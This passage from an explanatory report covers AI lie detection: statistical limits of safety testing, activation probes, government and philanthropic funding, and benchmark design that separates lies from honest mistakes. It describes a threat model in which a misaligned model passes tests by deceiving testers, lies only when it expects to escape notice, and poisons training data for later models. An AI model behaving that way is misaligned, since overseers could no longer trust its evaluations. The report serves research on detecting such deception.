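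Their main worry is a system that becomes misaligned, passes its safety tests by deceiving the testers, and then does harm after release, for example by poisoning the data used to train later models. A low rate of detected lies is weak evidence against this. If a check catches a share s of lies and finds none in n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

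3/(n × s).

If a check that catches 90% of lies finds none in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the model's rate of lying is about 0.1%. If the check catches only 1% of lies, the limit is 10%. If the model lies only when it expects to get away with it, the tests may provide no evidence about its behaviour after release. To argue that ordinary monitoring is enough, someone would need to know what share it catches of the lies that worry safety researchers, and nobody has a good sample of those lies.

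FAR.AI's researchers prefer to read the model's activations, because a model that lies strategically probably has to represent the truth it is hiding. They acknowledge that it is unclear how well such detectors work on new kinds of lies. EleutherAI's results are discouraging, since each of the five linear probes it tested ranked lies and honest replies the wrong way round on at least one dataset.

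### What governments and foundations fund

The largest relevant public programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and £27 million for the first 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

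UK AISI's *Interpretability*, part of the project's call for research, lists lie detection first and aims for systems that are "honest and forthcoming". It doesn't use the phrase "latent knowledge", but one of its listed questions is whether researchers who look for a model's belief are instead finding what the model thinks its user believes. This is the human simulator problem under another name. UK AISI's alignment team also wants to fund theory on debate, in which AI systems argue and a judge decides, because in some versions honesty can be intractably harder than deception.

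We can't tell from a call for research how the money was spent. Of the three grants the institute chose to describe in detail, the closest to this topic went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. Its planned "Scientist AI" would track how trustworthy its sources are and separate fact from opinion, while a second component, trained to have as little agency as possible, would check its hypotheses. This design could reduce both ordinary errors and deception.

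Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, distinguishes more sharply between improving accuracy and reducing deception. Its 2026 call offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and reducing contradictions between what a model says and what it internally represents as true. Work on making a model's reasoning more accurate was out of scope unless the researchers also measured its effect on deception. Research on claims made with a misleading level of confidence did qualify, so some hallucination research could too. Applicants also had to aim for tools that outperform methods without access to the model's weights, which EleutherAI's results suggest is hard.

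The field remains small. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 9 papers on extracting latent knowledge and 11 on lie and deception detectors, compared with 33 on reverse-engineering models. Its funders' motives are also partly commercial, which favours work on honesty that customers can see. In the government's press release, the UK's AI minister justified alignment research partly by calling trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption, and the Alignment Project offers access to venture capital for commercial products.

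### Work worth funding on either view

Datasets in which researchers have verified what the model believes could be useful to people who expect AI to go well, who can use them to find out whether a wrong answer calls for better retrieval or different training. People who expect disaster could want the same datasets because they need them to check a lie detector before relying on it.

These datasets are also cheap. For the 2026 contest, *Red Team*, from Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, offered each team up to $27,000, including computing costs, to create datasets of lies in which the model's beliefs are measured separately. Nine teams took part, so the datasets would have cost at most $243,000 in total, well under half the average Alignment Project grant.

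Tests that score accuracy and honesty separately, such as MASK, are similarly appealing. In *Truthful and honest AI*, Evans had already asked for benchmarks that measure both.

The main objection is that companies will adapt shared tools to the use that earns money. They can measure how many invented citations a detector catches, and customers will value that, but they will get no credit for catching a lie about something no one can check. Developers may also train models against the detector, which makes it less trustworthy as a monitor. EleutherAI's detector shifted towards fact-checking even without commercial pressure, because fact-checking scored well on the leaderboard.

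Better test design can prevent some of this. Suppose a detector examines four answers about the lighthouse, which opened in 1871:

| Model's belief | Its answer | Ideal fact-checker | Ideal lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 1871 | Passes it | Passes it |
| 1871 | 1817 | Flags it | Flags it |
| 1817 | 1817 | Flags it | Passes it |
| 1817 | 1871 | Passes it | Flags it |

If a dataset contains only answers like the first two, a fact-checker will get a perfect score for detecting lies. A funder could instead require a separate score for distinguishing lies from honest mistakes, using only false answers. An ideal fact-checker would flag all of them and get an AUROC of 0.5, so a company couldn't improve that score just by checking facts better.

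Such a test still needs correct labels for what the model believes, and researchers can't get them by asking neutral questions if the model also hides its belief when answering those.
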